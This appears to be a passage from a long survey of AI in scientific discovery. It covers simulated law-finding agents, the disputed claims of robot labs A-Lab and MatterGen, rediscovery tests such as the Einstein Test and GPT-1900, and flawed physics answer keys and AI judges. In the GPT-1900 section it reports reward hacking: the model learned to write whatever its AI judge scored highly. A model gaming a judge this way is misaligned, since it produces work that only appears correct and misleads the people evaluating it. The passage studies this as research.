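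Albert worked in five virtual worlds, each with three to six instruments and about five unfamiliar rules. With GPT-5.5, it found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causes and effects. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every rule in the world of causes and effects but only two in chemistry. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. The scoring was lenient because it counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalise false rules.

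In another test by Rowstron and Chadha, Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, and lost points for each experiment after the fifteenth. When the models could write their own analysis programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. A method that works well in a simulator may be impractical in a laboratory where each experiment takes a week.

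All these agents were told that there was a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without that hint. The models explored a simulated room with balls and boxes, without a task, and in most scenes one physical law had been altered. GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with experiments in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models never did. With an explicit task and a clue, Astra's success rate rose to 28.6%.

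One of Astra's successes involved a textbook example of an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, each took on the other's colour. Either the balls were swapping colours, or each was changing to the opposite colour regardless of what it hit. Astra made two red balls collide, which would leave them red if balls swap colours and turn them blue if each one flips. They stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

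Allowing Astra more experiments did not by itself improve its success rate. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 actions to 500, Astra still stopped after about 40, sometimes with questions unanswered. Errors in the observations are another problem. *NewtonBench* (2025) tested 11 earlier models on discovering altered versions of known laws and found the models extremely sensitive to such errors.

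### What robot laboratories have found

An automated laboratory runs the same cycle with physical experiments. Software picks one, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next.

The best-known example is A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which tried to make compounds that calculations predicted would be stable. Robots mixed and heated powders and measured the products with X-rays. If the software's analysis indicated that the target had not formed, the software changed the recipe. In November 2023, the team announced that A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, Chemistry World reported.

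The weak point was identifying the products. X-rays scatter off the layers of atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the pattern calculated for the target. Different crystals can produce almost the same pattern, so a good match doesn't prove the target is there.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products (the 41 and two more that had needed human help) and concluded that none was new. They thought A-Lab had misidentified most of them. In about two-thirds of the cases, the predicted compound had each element in its own fixed positions, while the real product was probably a known material in which two elements share positions at random. X-rays can barely distinguish the two arrangements if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. Because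 a pattern that matches the target may also match a known material, Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming a new material has to show why known materials explain the pattern less well.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied early in the dispute that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray data. In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, saying that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake. After checking the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. This leaves 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%.

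The critics were therefore right about novelty. The two sides still disagree about how many products A-Lab identified correctly, although independent reviewers assessed the new analysis before Nature published the correction. Both sides used A-Lab's own X-ray patterns, so neither analysis shows whether another laboratory would get the same compounds from the same recipes. The robots worked for 17 days, but the argument about what they made went on for about two years before the correction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes more generally that a laboratory can't detect failures that its instruments don't measure.

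A similar problem arose in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes materials with requested properties. Microsoft requested a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and MatterGen proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Chemists in Shenzhen made it by ordinary methods and measured 169 gigapascals, reasonably close to the target. But the metal atoms in the sample shared positions at random, unlike those in the predicted crystal. According to a later crystallographic analysis, the sample was a material that had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. This made the claim of novelty much weaker, though the prediction of the property was still a success.

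Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University, which grows semiconductors a few atoms thick, posted a paper on a more recent result in August 2026. In ScienceNet's *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (2026), Wang says his students expected to spend months adjusting the furnace. An AI system chose settings based on published papers and the details of the group's equipment, and the material grew on the first attempt. Wang describes this as collaboration between people and AI, not a fully automatic loop. One success in one laboratory can't show how often the AI's settings work, or whether a lucky human guess would have done as well.

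Proposing materials is still easier than making them. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, tests models on finding heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed an average of four materials per run that passed computational checks, and Claude Opus 5 proposed 3.4. Only one of the seven models' materials had a plausible method of production, and the company was still trying to confirm its results in the laboratory.

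### Whether cheap experiments would be enough

Optimists expect robots to remove the bottleneck. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) argues that for more than a century science has moved at the pace of one researcher at one bench, doing one experiment at a time. It describes a shared facility at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet. A scientist types in a goal, software turns it into instructions for the instruments, and mobile robots carry samples from one instrument to another. Another group has built seven automated laboratories for work ranging from medicines to polymers.

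The case for speeding up experiments is strong in chemistry and materials science. A sample often takes hours or days to make, many laboratories can work at once, and a failed experiment costs little. By Amdahl's law, the time spent on experiments limits the gain from faster theorising, and shortening the experiments removes that limit. The disputes over A-Lab and MatterGen are about how to interpret measurements, and taking more kinds of measurement on each sample would settle many such questions.

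The case is much weaker for fundamental physics, where the useful experiments are often enormous or impossible. Many theories of quantum gravity make clearly different predictions only near the Planck energy, about 10¹⁹ times the energy contained in a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10⁻¹⁵ of that. A collider of the same design that reached the Planck energy would need a ring roughly 2,500 light-years around. Even CERN's proposed next collider, with a 91-kilometre ring, would not start running before the 2040s. Robots might help build it sooner, but they can't run a thousand such colliders in parallel.

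Simulations can't replace experiments, because a simulator only computes what follows from the laws someone programmed into it. For example, a simulated collider based on today's theories would produce results that agree with them, even if those theories are wrong.

Physicists have some cheaper ways to probe high energies indirectly. Undiscovered heavy particles could make one side of an electron slightly more positive than the other. In 2023 a team in Boulder, Colorado, used trapped molecules to look for this asymmetry, with equipment that fits in a laboratory. They found none, which rules out many theories with particles too heavy for the Large Hadron Collider to produce. An AI could look for more experiments of this kind, and each could test many theories at once. But if physicists did find an asymmetry, many types of particle could have caused it, and they would need further measurements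 to tell which.

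## Testing AI on discoveries already made

Old theories are easier to check than new ones because physicists have already done the experiments. In a *rediscovery test*, testers give an AI only what people knew before a discovery, ask it to make the discovery, and compare its answer with what scientists later found.

### Hassabis's question and the Einstein Test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a language model trained on human knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. According to Science and Technology Daily, Hassabis thinks this could test for general AI. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version of the test, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the target.

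The cutoff year determines which parts of a discovery the test covers. Einstein's main clue to general relativity was the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody in a small closed room can tell gravity from acceleration. He published it in 1907, so a model trained on everything up to 1911 could have learned it from its training data. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of spacetime and find the equations, which took Einstein four more years. To test whether an AI could come up with the principle itself, testers would need a cutoff before the end of 1907.

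In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a protocol, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers give a testing team the AI system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it. The system may train on this collection and consult it during the test, and the team checks that it has no other source of knowledge.
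3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time were facing.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for the result of an experiment that people could have done at the time, they supply the data. If the experiment was impossible then, they say so, and the system can suggest another, which the experts have to get done.
5. The test ends when the system says it has succeeded, gives up, or insists on a wrong answer. To pass, it needs a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

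The proposers left the details open, including time limits and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

The research assistants are a good idea because they let the system choose its own experiments, but they would also have to pass on the mistakes of the period. An AI that proposed special relativity in 1905 and asked for a new measurement of fast electrons should get Kaufmann's results, which fitted relativity worse than they fitted rival theories. Sending accurate modern figures instead would give away part of the answer.

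### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version of such a test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, uses GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model was trained on general text, then on more physics texts, then on examples of physics questions with answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on "contradictions", observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain. These included the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot bodies, and radioactive decay. The model had to work out why its physics failed, and an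 AI judge's scores served as the reward.

Its best-known answer, on the photoelectric effect, was the suggestion that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. Science and Technology Daily considers this close to the idea of light quanta, but Einstein's 1905 explanation also gave the energy of each quantum, a constant times the light's frequency. This implies that brighter light knocks out more electrons but not faster ones, and that bluer light knocks out faster ones. Neither prediction follows from the model's answer, which gives no energy for each pulse. The phrase might not have been new either, since the physicist George Stokes had explained X-rays in the 1890s as a succession of independent pulses in the ether.

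Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift, which had led towards general relativity. According to Science and Technology Daily, the model failed in most cases. It wrote plausible-sounding physics, but mostly imitated old texts without working out how the phenomena were related.

Training the model on the judge's scores taught it to write whatever the judge scored highly, as often happens when the score is flawed. Hla published this version from training step 385, where its score on his physics evaluation peaked, and a later version did better. Choosing a version by its score on modern questions also relies on already knowing the answers.

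### Keeping later knowledge out

A model trained on text about relativity can't rediscover it, so the training text must not mention it. Two larger projects show how hard this is to ensure. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie-1930, a model trained on English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which they describe in *A Language Model from 1913*. Neither model can be fairly tested on special relativity, which was in print before their cutoffs, but both show how well a cutoff keeps out later text.

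Luo and colleagues collected events since 1700 from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model about 1,744 of them. A modern model marked the answers. In the table, a model "knows" an event if it correctly adds something to the description in the question, even if it gets the year wrong. The last column shows scores on the harder part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, most with four answer choices.

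| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Earlier events known | Later events known | ARC, harder part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

(The figures for events come from versions trained to answer questions, and the ARC scores from the versions before that training.)

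The leaks of later information look tiny, and some of the apparent ones could be lucky guesses. But TypewriterLM could answer questions about only a fifth of the events before its cutoff, so similar questions about later events would probably miss most of what had leaked in. Talkie-1930 named the US president of 1936 and could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume of a long-running series under the year the series began, so volumes from the 1960s can pass a filter for 1913. This is a particular problem for a test on relativity because *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's 1905 paper, began in the eighteenth century.

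Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, because they usually use a modern model to help. Talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to write practice conversations with it. They admit that this makes its behaviour anachronistic, and a smaller version wrote in listicles after the training. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They built its example answers from passages in old books, using only words from the passage and a short list of words such as "the". They still used Claude Opus to write the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked.

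Even a small risk of leakage makes a correct answer hard to interpret. Suppose a tester gives a model a 1% chance of working out special relativity itself and a 1% chance of producing the theory from a leaked passage. If the model then gives the right answer, the two explanations are equally likely.

### Making a modern model forget

Training a model from scratch on old text is expensive and produces a weak model, so some researchers start with a modern one and try to hide the discovery from it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed well-known computer science algorithms from models using "unlearning", extra training that suppresses a model's recall of a topic. The models then failed to reinvent nearly half of them. Even without unlearning, preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name cut its success rate by 19–39%,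 which suggests that it had relied heavily on memory.

Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as a rough upper limit on what the models can invent, because some knowledge of the algorithm probably remains. But unlearning might also damage skills the models need to reinvent the algorithm, so the limit isn't strict.

Another method is to disguise the question. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, strip landmark discoveries of their technical terms and pose them as puzzles. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how much a disguise matters. A model with 20 billion parameters had to pick between two competing explanations, such as relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and the right answer was the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. Across three historical episodes and two invented ones, the model was right 87% of the time with the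 real names and 48% with every name replaced, where guessing would give 50%.

Part of the drop must come from losing words that carry meaning, because removing the names also cut accuracy on the invented episodes, from 83% to 25%, and those can't have been in the model's training data. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks.

The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time, however the theory was disguised. It could recognise the theory from the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), whichever letters were used. Special relativity is the most popular example of a discovery for AI to repeat, but it may be one of the hardest to disguise.

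### Questions that point to the answer

Even when the training text excludes the discovery, a question can give much of it away. Benrimoh and colleagues warn testers against an accidental "guiding hand", but one of their own examples has this fault. They suggest that a system tested on special relativity could be asked to explain time dilation. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, so the question reveals one of the theory's strangest predictions.

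Hla's prompts described real observations from the period, which is fairer, but he chose them knowing which ones had mattered. Physics had many unexplained observations in the 1890s. Astronomers had found a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere that matched no known element, and they attributed it to a new one, "coronium". Decades later, the line turned out to come from iron at a very high temperature. A physicist in 1899 had no way to know that the photoelectric effect, rather than the green line, would lead to quantum theory. A model given only the photoelectric effect doesn't have to choose which observation to pursue.

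Giving a model the lift thought experiment reveals much more of the answer, because imagining the lift was a large part of the discovery. The library itself may contain a milder hint. If people were more likely to preserve and digitise old papers that later proved important, the papers that led to relativity will be more prominent in the surviving text than they were at the time.

A fair question would probably be closer to "here is all of physics, find what is wrong with it". Few systems would get far with that, and testers would have little idea how to grade the many answers that differed from relativity but still made some sense.

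### A judge who knows how it turned out

A rediscovery test compares an AI's theory with the accepted one. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) does this systematically by breaking the main finding of a known paper into smaller discoveries and grading agents on each. This is a sensible way to test agents when the answer is known, but it can't be used on an open question because there is no paper to take the smaller discoveries from.

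Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1912 wrote 10,000 theories of gravity, and one of them was general relativity. A judge with a modern textbook could find it quickly, and the model would pass the test. Physicists at the time would have had no good way to choose among the theories. Even Einstein preferred the wrong equations in 1913. The test therefore measures whether a model can produce the right theory among its candidates, but not whether anyone could recognise it without already knowing the answer.

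If the judge's scores also serve as a reward, they become another way for modern physics to leak to the model. A thousand pass-or-fail scores can carry up to a thousand bits of information, and Einstein's two postulates, in well-compressed English, would take fewer. A model trained this way could learn from its scores which ideas later physicists accepted, even if its training text contained no modern physics.

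Judging the results is also hard, even with hindsight. In 1897 the physicist Joseph Larmor published equations close to Einstein's transformation and noticed that electrons in a moving system would orbit more slowly. A model limited to text from before 1900 could fairly have read this. If it produced the factor √(1 − v²/c²), a judge looking for the right formula might give it a pass when it had only copied Larmor, who believed in the ether. The Einstein Test's standard of formal equivalence has the same problem, because it can't distinguish Einstein's theory from Lorentz's.

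It might be better to use old discoveries to test the judge. Testers could give a judge with a 1911 cutoff a mix of theories, including general relativity, and see which it ranked highest. Talkie's developers hope to use models trained on old text as judges, though for teaching conversation, not for choosing theories.

Benrimoh and colleagues also describe a forward-looking version of their test, in which an AI receives all current knowledge and tries to make new breakthroughs. They think success on old discoveries could signal success on new ones. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems passed the historical tests but still found no comparable theory today, the remaining theories might be too complex or impossible to test. Another possibility is that an AI has already written down the right theory and nobody can tell it from the others.

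### Zahavy's argument

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy argues that a current language model could not invent general relativity from what Einstein knew. He starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. As *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) explains, the diagram has experience at the bottom and the axioms of a theory at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to statements that people can test against experience. No logical path leads from experience up to the axioms, so a scientist has to jump.

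Zahavy then asks which kind of reasoning could make the jump.

- *Induction* finds a general rule in many examples. Einstein had only Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet, Vulcan. A program trained to reduce its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might have patched Newton's theory with something like Vulcan.
- *Deduction* works out what follows from axioms, so it can't supply them. Zahavy thinks a modern model could do this part well. It might notice that Maxwell's equations clash with a shared time, and if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive general relativity.
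- *Abduction* proposes a new cause or rule to explain something surprising. This is the jump, and Zahavy argues that language models have no mechanism for it.

Einstein made his own jump in 1907, when he realised that a man falling off a roof would not feel gravity. Zahavy argues that Einstein imagined the physical sensation and built the axiom from it. Language models process words about falling but have never felt it. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world to act in, where it could cut a lift's cable and see what happens, as well as watch videos of lifts.

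If Zahavy is right, the 1911 test is easier than it looks, because a model that had read Einstein's 1907 article would already have the axiom that Zahavy thinks it could never invent.

### Objections

The weakest step is the one from Einstein's imagination to what all discovery requires. Much of the falling man's experience follows from Newton's mechanics without any imagined sensation. If gravity gives every object the same downward acceleration g, then an object's height x obeys

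d²x/dt² = −g + F/m

where m is its mass and F is any other force on it. Measure height from a falling room instead, so that X = x + gt²/2, and the equation becomes

d²X/dt² = F/m

Inside a freely falling lift, gravity seems to disappear. Newton proved a version of this in 1687, so a model could find it in a book or derive it. Einstein went much further by assuming that it holds for all of physics, including light and clocks. Nobody has felt a beam of light bend in a lift, so it isn't obvious that having a body would help a model make that assumption.

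Max Planck's work on the light from hot bodies is another counterexample. In 1900 he assumed that energy is exchanged in separate amounts, E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) describes this as an assumption with no place in classical mechanics. Planck reached it while trying to justify a formula that already fitted good measurements, and no bodily experience suggests it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) applies Zahavy's question to mathematics and finds that none of his three kinds of reasoning alone explains where new ideas come from.

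People have also disputed Zahavy's history. He writes that Einstein's 1905 theory resolved the contradictions of the Michelson–Morley experiment. Einstein's paper never names that experiment, though he had read a book by Lorentz that discussed it. The experiment didn't point clearly to relativity either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists, including Michelson, kept the ether and supposed that something was hiding its effects. Zahavy also simplifies the case of Vulcan. Astronomers had searched for the planet during eclipses and had largely given up on it by 1908, so Mercury's orbit was real evidence that something was wrong. Zahavy says he is not a historian of physics and relies on established accounts. These corrections don't refute his point that Einstein had very little data.

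Experiments on current models have tested only parts of the claim. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested models on mathematical problems with a usual answer, and then on versions with constraints that ruled it out. Three commercial models gave the usual answer in 106 of 108 ordinary cases and the correct new one in 159 of 162 constrained cases. So they can give up the usual answer when they are told why it fails. The experiment didn't test whether they can find the reason themselves, as Einstein had to.

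AI's recent successes in mathematics count against a broad reading of Zahavy's title. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, whose group ran the planetary-orbit experiments, called this real conceptual progress because the model introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He added that it combined ideas already in the literature. *The Socratic PAUSE* notes that laboratories have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist, an AI research system, and describes Zahavy's limit as still open to debate. Neither the Erdős result nor the Co-Scientist hypotheses involved new axioms for physics.

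Zahavy later wrote that he had one particular jump in mind and was not claiming that language models can't make discoveries. He said he might be wrong, and that larger versions of current systems might make that jump.

### What a small model's failure shows

GPT-1900 is far too weak for Machina Mirabilis to settle the matter, though the paper might seem to support Zahavy. The model scored 23.9% on the harder science questions, about what random guessing would give. The questions use modern English and some modern knowledge, which puts it at a disadvantage. But when Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, of common sense, in the style of the 1800s, its score rose by only about four percentage points. It can also take in just 2,048 tokens at a time, far fewer than Einstein's 1905 paper contains. Few people would expect a model with these limitations to invent relativity, so its failure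 doesn't show that language models can't.

More computing power won't easily fix this, because the supply of old text is limited. Llama 3, a family of models from 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as GPT-1900. Scanning more books and adding other languages would help, but a collection of text written through 1904 would still be smaller than the modern internet. A small model's success would be more informative than its failure, if testers could rule out leaks and hints.

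Researchers can get around the shortage by testing a modern model on discoveries made after its training cutoff, as Owen and Bye did when they asked agents to match a recently published training technique. The model can then be any size, and its training text needs no historical filter. But discoveries on the scale of relativity are rare, and physicists may need decades to confirm one. By then, every new model's training text will include it.

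## Human and AI judges in place of a verifier

When there is no automatic verifier, experiment or answer key, a human expert or an *AI judge* has to read a candidate and decide whether it looks right. An AI judge is a language model that scores candidates. In 2025, a physics paper got past several human experts and several AI judges.

### A criterion that passed its checks

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), a Physics Letters B article by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, proposes a test for whether certain changes to quantum mechanics conflict with relativity. The main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu wrote in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he thought this was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI.

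In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law for how a system's state changes over time is linear, meaning that the law doesn't depend on the state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg explored a nonlinear version, in which the law does depend on the state. For a spinning particle, one could add an influence that turns the spin about the vertical axis at a rate proportional to how far it leans up or down. Spins that lean up would then turn in the opposite direction from spins that lean down.

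Nicolas Gisin showed in 1990 that such a theory would let people send signals faster than light, and Joseph Polchinski published a similar result in 1991. In one version of the argument, Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of *entangled* particles. The two spins in each pair always come out opposite when Alice and Bob measure them along the same axis.

1. Alice measures her particles along the vertical. Each of Bob's particles now points straight up or straight down, so turning about the vertical does nothing to it. If Bob then measures along the north–south axis, he gets "north" half the time.
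2. Alice measures along an axis tilted 45 degrees towards the east instead. Half of Bob's spins now lean up and east, and the other half lean down and west. After a quarter turn in opposite directions, both halves lean north, and Bob gets "north" about 85% of the time.

Bob can therefore tell which measurement Alice chose without waiting for a light signal. The argument depends on entanglement and on Alice's measurement instantly changing the state of Bob's particles.

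Hsu was testing GPT-5 on one of his own earlier papers about nonlinear quantum mechanics when it suggested a different approach, using a formulation by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. Observers in relativity disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so there are many ways to slice spacetime into successive moments. In this formulation, one can push a slice forward a little at a single place. If two places, x and y, are too far apart for light to connect them, pushing the slice forward at x and then at y must give the same state as the reverse order.

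Let H(x) be the ordinary operator that drives the evolution at x, and let N(x) be the added part that depends on the state. Pushing the slice at y changes the state, which may change N(x). Call the rate of that change D(x, y). The condition is then

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(D(x, y) − D(y, x)) = 0

where [A, B] means AB − BA and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.

Hsu used separate copies of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max to propose steps and to check them. DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 also took part in the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Hsu derived the equation a second way, by comparing the results of applying two small pushes in either order. He also checked the whole paper himself, and the journal's referees accepted it.

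In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, compared Hsu's three nonlinear examples with linear theories of the same form and showed that the criterion tests something else. A theory is local here if its law at each point involves only quantities at that point.

| Theory | Linear? | Local? | Result of the criterion |
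|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantum field theory | yes | yes | passes |
| Linear theory that links distant points directly | yes | no | fails |
| Weinberg's nonlinear term | no | yes | passes |
| Nonlinear term that depends on averages elsewhere | no | no | fails |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's model, which depends on averages in the past | no | no | fails |

The results match the "local" column regardless of the "linear" one. Weinberg's theory passes even though Gisin had shown that it allows faster-than-light signals. It passes because the criterion compares two small steps of smooth evolution, and Alice's measurement is not such a step.

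Hsu noticed that Weinberg's theory passes his criterion, provided that operators at distant points can act in either order. He then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property, and so the theory fails. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, proved that the property survives when the nonlinear term is local. Hsu had therefore tried his criterion on a case with a known answer, but he used a mistaken argument to dismiss a result that should have worried him.

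Most of the checks tested whether the equation followed from the requirement about slices, and it does. They were much less suited to testing whether that requirement captures the conflict Gisin found. A correct Lean proof of the wrong statement has a similar problem. Using five models helped less than it might seem, because models tend to make the same errors. Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper, and recognised it only after explicit prompting. Newer models might do better.

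Oppenheim also missed it at first. In the original version of his blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he called the paper unnecessary because physicists had known the answer for 35 years, but he saw no reason to think it was wrong. He added the correction on 7 December.

Hsu replied in the comments that his conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since they rule out a model by David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran. Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes Gisin's argument, but Oppenheim thinks the argument already covers it. Hsu agreed that nonlinearity is very hard to fit into quantum mechanics, but thought the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri partly sides with Hsu, saying that the criterion can't catch every bad theory but may still be useful against theories whose nonlocality is hidden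 in how they depend on the state.

The critics don't fully agree with each other either. Diósi accepts the criterion as a test of whether predictions depend on the slicing, and treats faster-than-light signals as a separate problem. Kajuri raised an objection that neither of the other two had used, based on a result from the 1990s. Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan had shown that, with more than one dimension of space, evolving even a simple quantum field between arbitrary slices generally breaks the standard mathematical framework. Hsu answered that this affects evolution from one slice to a distant one, not the small pushes in his condition.

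Although the question was mathematical and needed no new measurement, five models, the referees and an experienced author failed to catch the mistake, and the specialists who found it still describe it differently.

### When the answer key is wrong

Human experts can also reject a right answer. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the 50 unpublished physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Contributors often made a problem by changing something in one of their recent calculations, such as the number of spacetime dimensions, so that the answer was new but could be found with known methods. A world expert would typically need about a day to solve one.

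The researchers wanted a program to mark the answers, but physicists can write the same formula in many ways, so the researchers supplied values for the quantities in each formula and asked for numbers. For example, one contributor had asked for the rate at which axions, hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The final version of the question specified the material and the axion's speed, and asked for the rate at two axion masses.

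With web access, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. Astra's score reached 49 only after the experts corrected errors it had exposed in their own solutions. Its average cost was under $3 per problem. The one problem that no model solved gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it. This was a rare case of working back from data to a law, though Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involved some play on the wording.

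This kind of correction covers only problems where the model's answer and the key disagree. If both had the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, but some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the two answers were not always independent.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a group led from Yale University (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same fault on a larger scale. They asked physicists to examine questions from well-known tests. For four of the tests, they looked for the cause whenever all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at a question had been marked wrong.

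| Test | Questions examined | Faulty question or key | Faulty marking | Model really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the marking program gave the model zero.

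After the experts corrected, repaired or removed faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics and from 32% to 87.5% on CritPt, a test of research-level problems. The scores before and after cover different sets of questions, so they can be compared only roughly. On the four tests in the table, the physicists examined only rejected answers, so any wrong answers that had been accepted would still count towards the score.

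In both studies, the experts could settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, because the problem fixed the theory, the starting conditions and the quantity to find, and so had one right answer. An AI and a physicist who disagree about whether a new theory is true can't settle it that way.

Chandra and colleagues say that calculation comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something one can calculate. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Suvrat Raju, who helped to organise the test, told Kagan-Kans that he plans no second version, because the first reached the limit of well-defined calculations. He said one can keep asking AI about open research, "but that's not an evaluation".

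AI's results are much weaker on less well-defined work. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, but the agents did not fully solve any of them. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. For each task, an agent has to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. Programs check the results, and the rest is graded using experts' marking guides. The best of 26 model set-ups passed 46 of its 168 runs, or 27%. A manual review attributed the failures more to loose reasoning and limited intuition than to gaps in knowledge. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, said in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model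 to explain it.

### How well AI judges check proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test for an AI judge because a proof is either correct or incorrect, even when nobody has written it in Lean. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work an AI judge can save the experts who make the final decision.

They treat the judge's two possible errors differently, because passing a wrong proof wastes some of an expert's time, while rejecting a right one may lose a rare discovery for good. They therefore limit the share of right proofs that the judge may reject to, say, 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. In the precision formula, this means keeping t, the chance of accepting a right candidate, at 95% or more while lowering f, the false positive rate.

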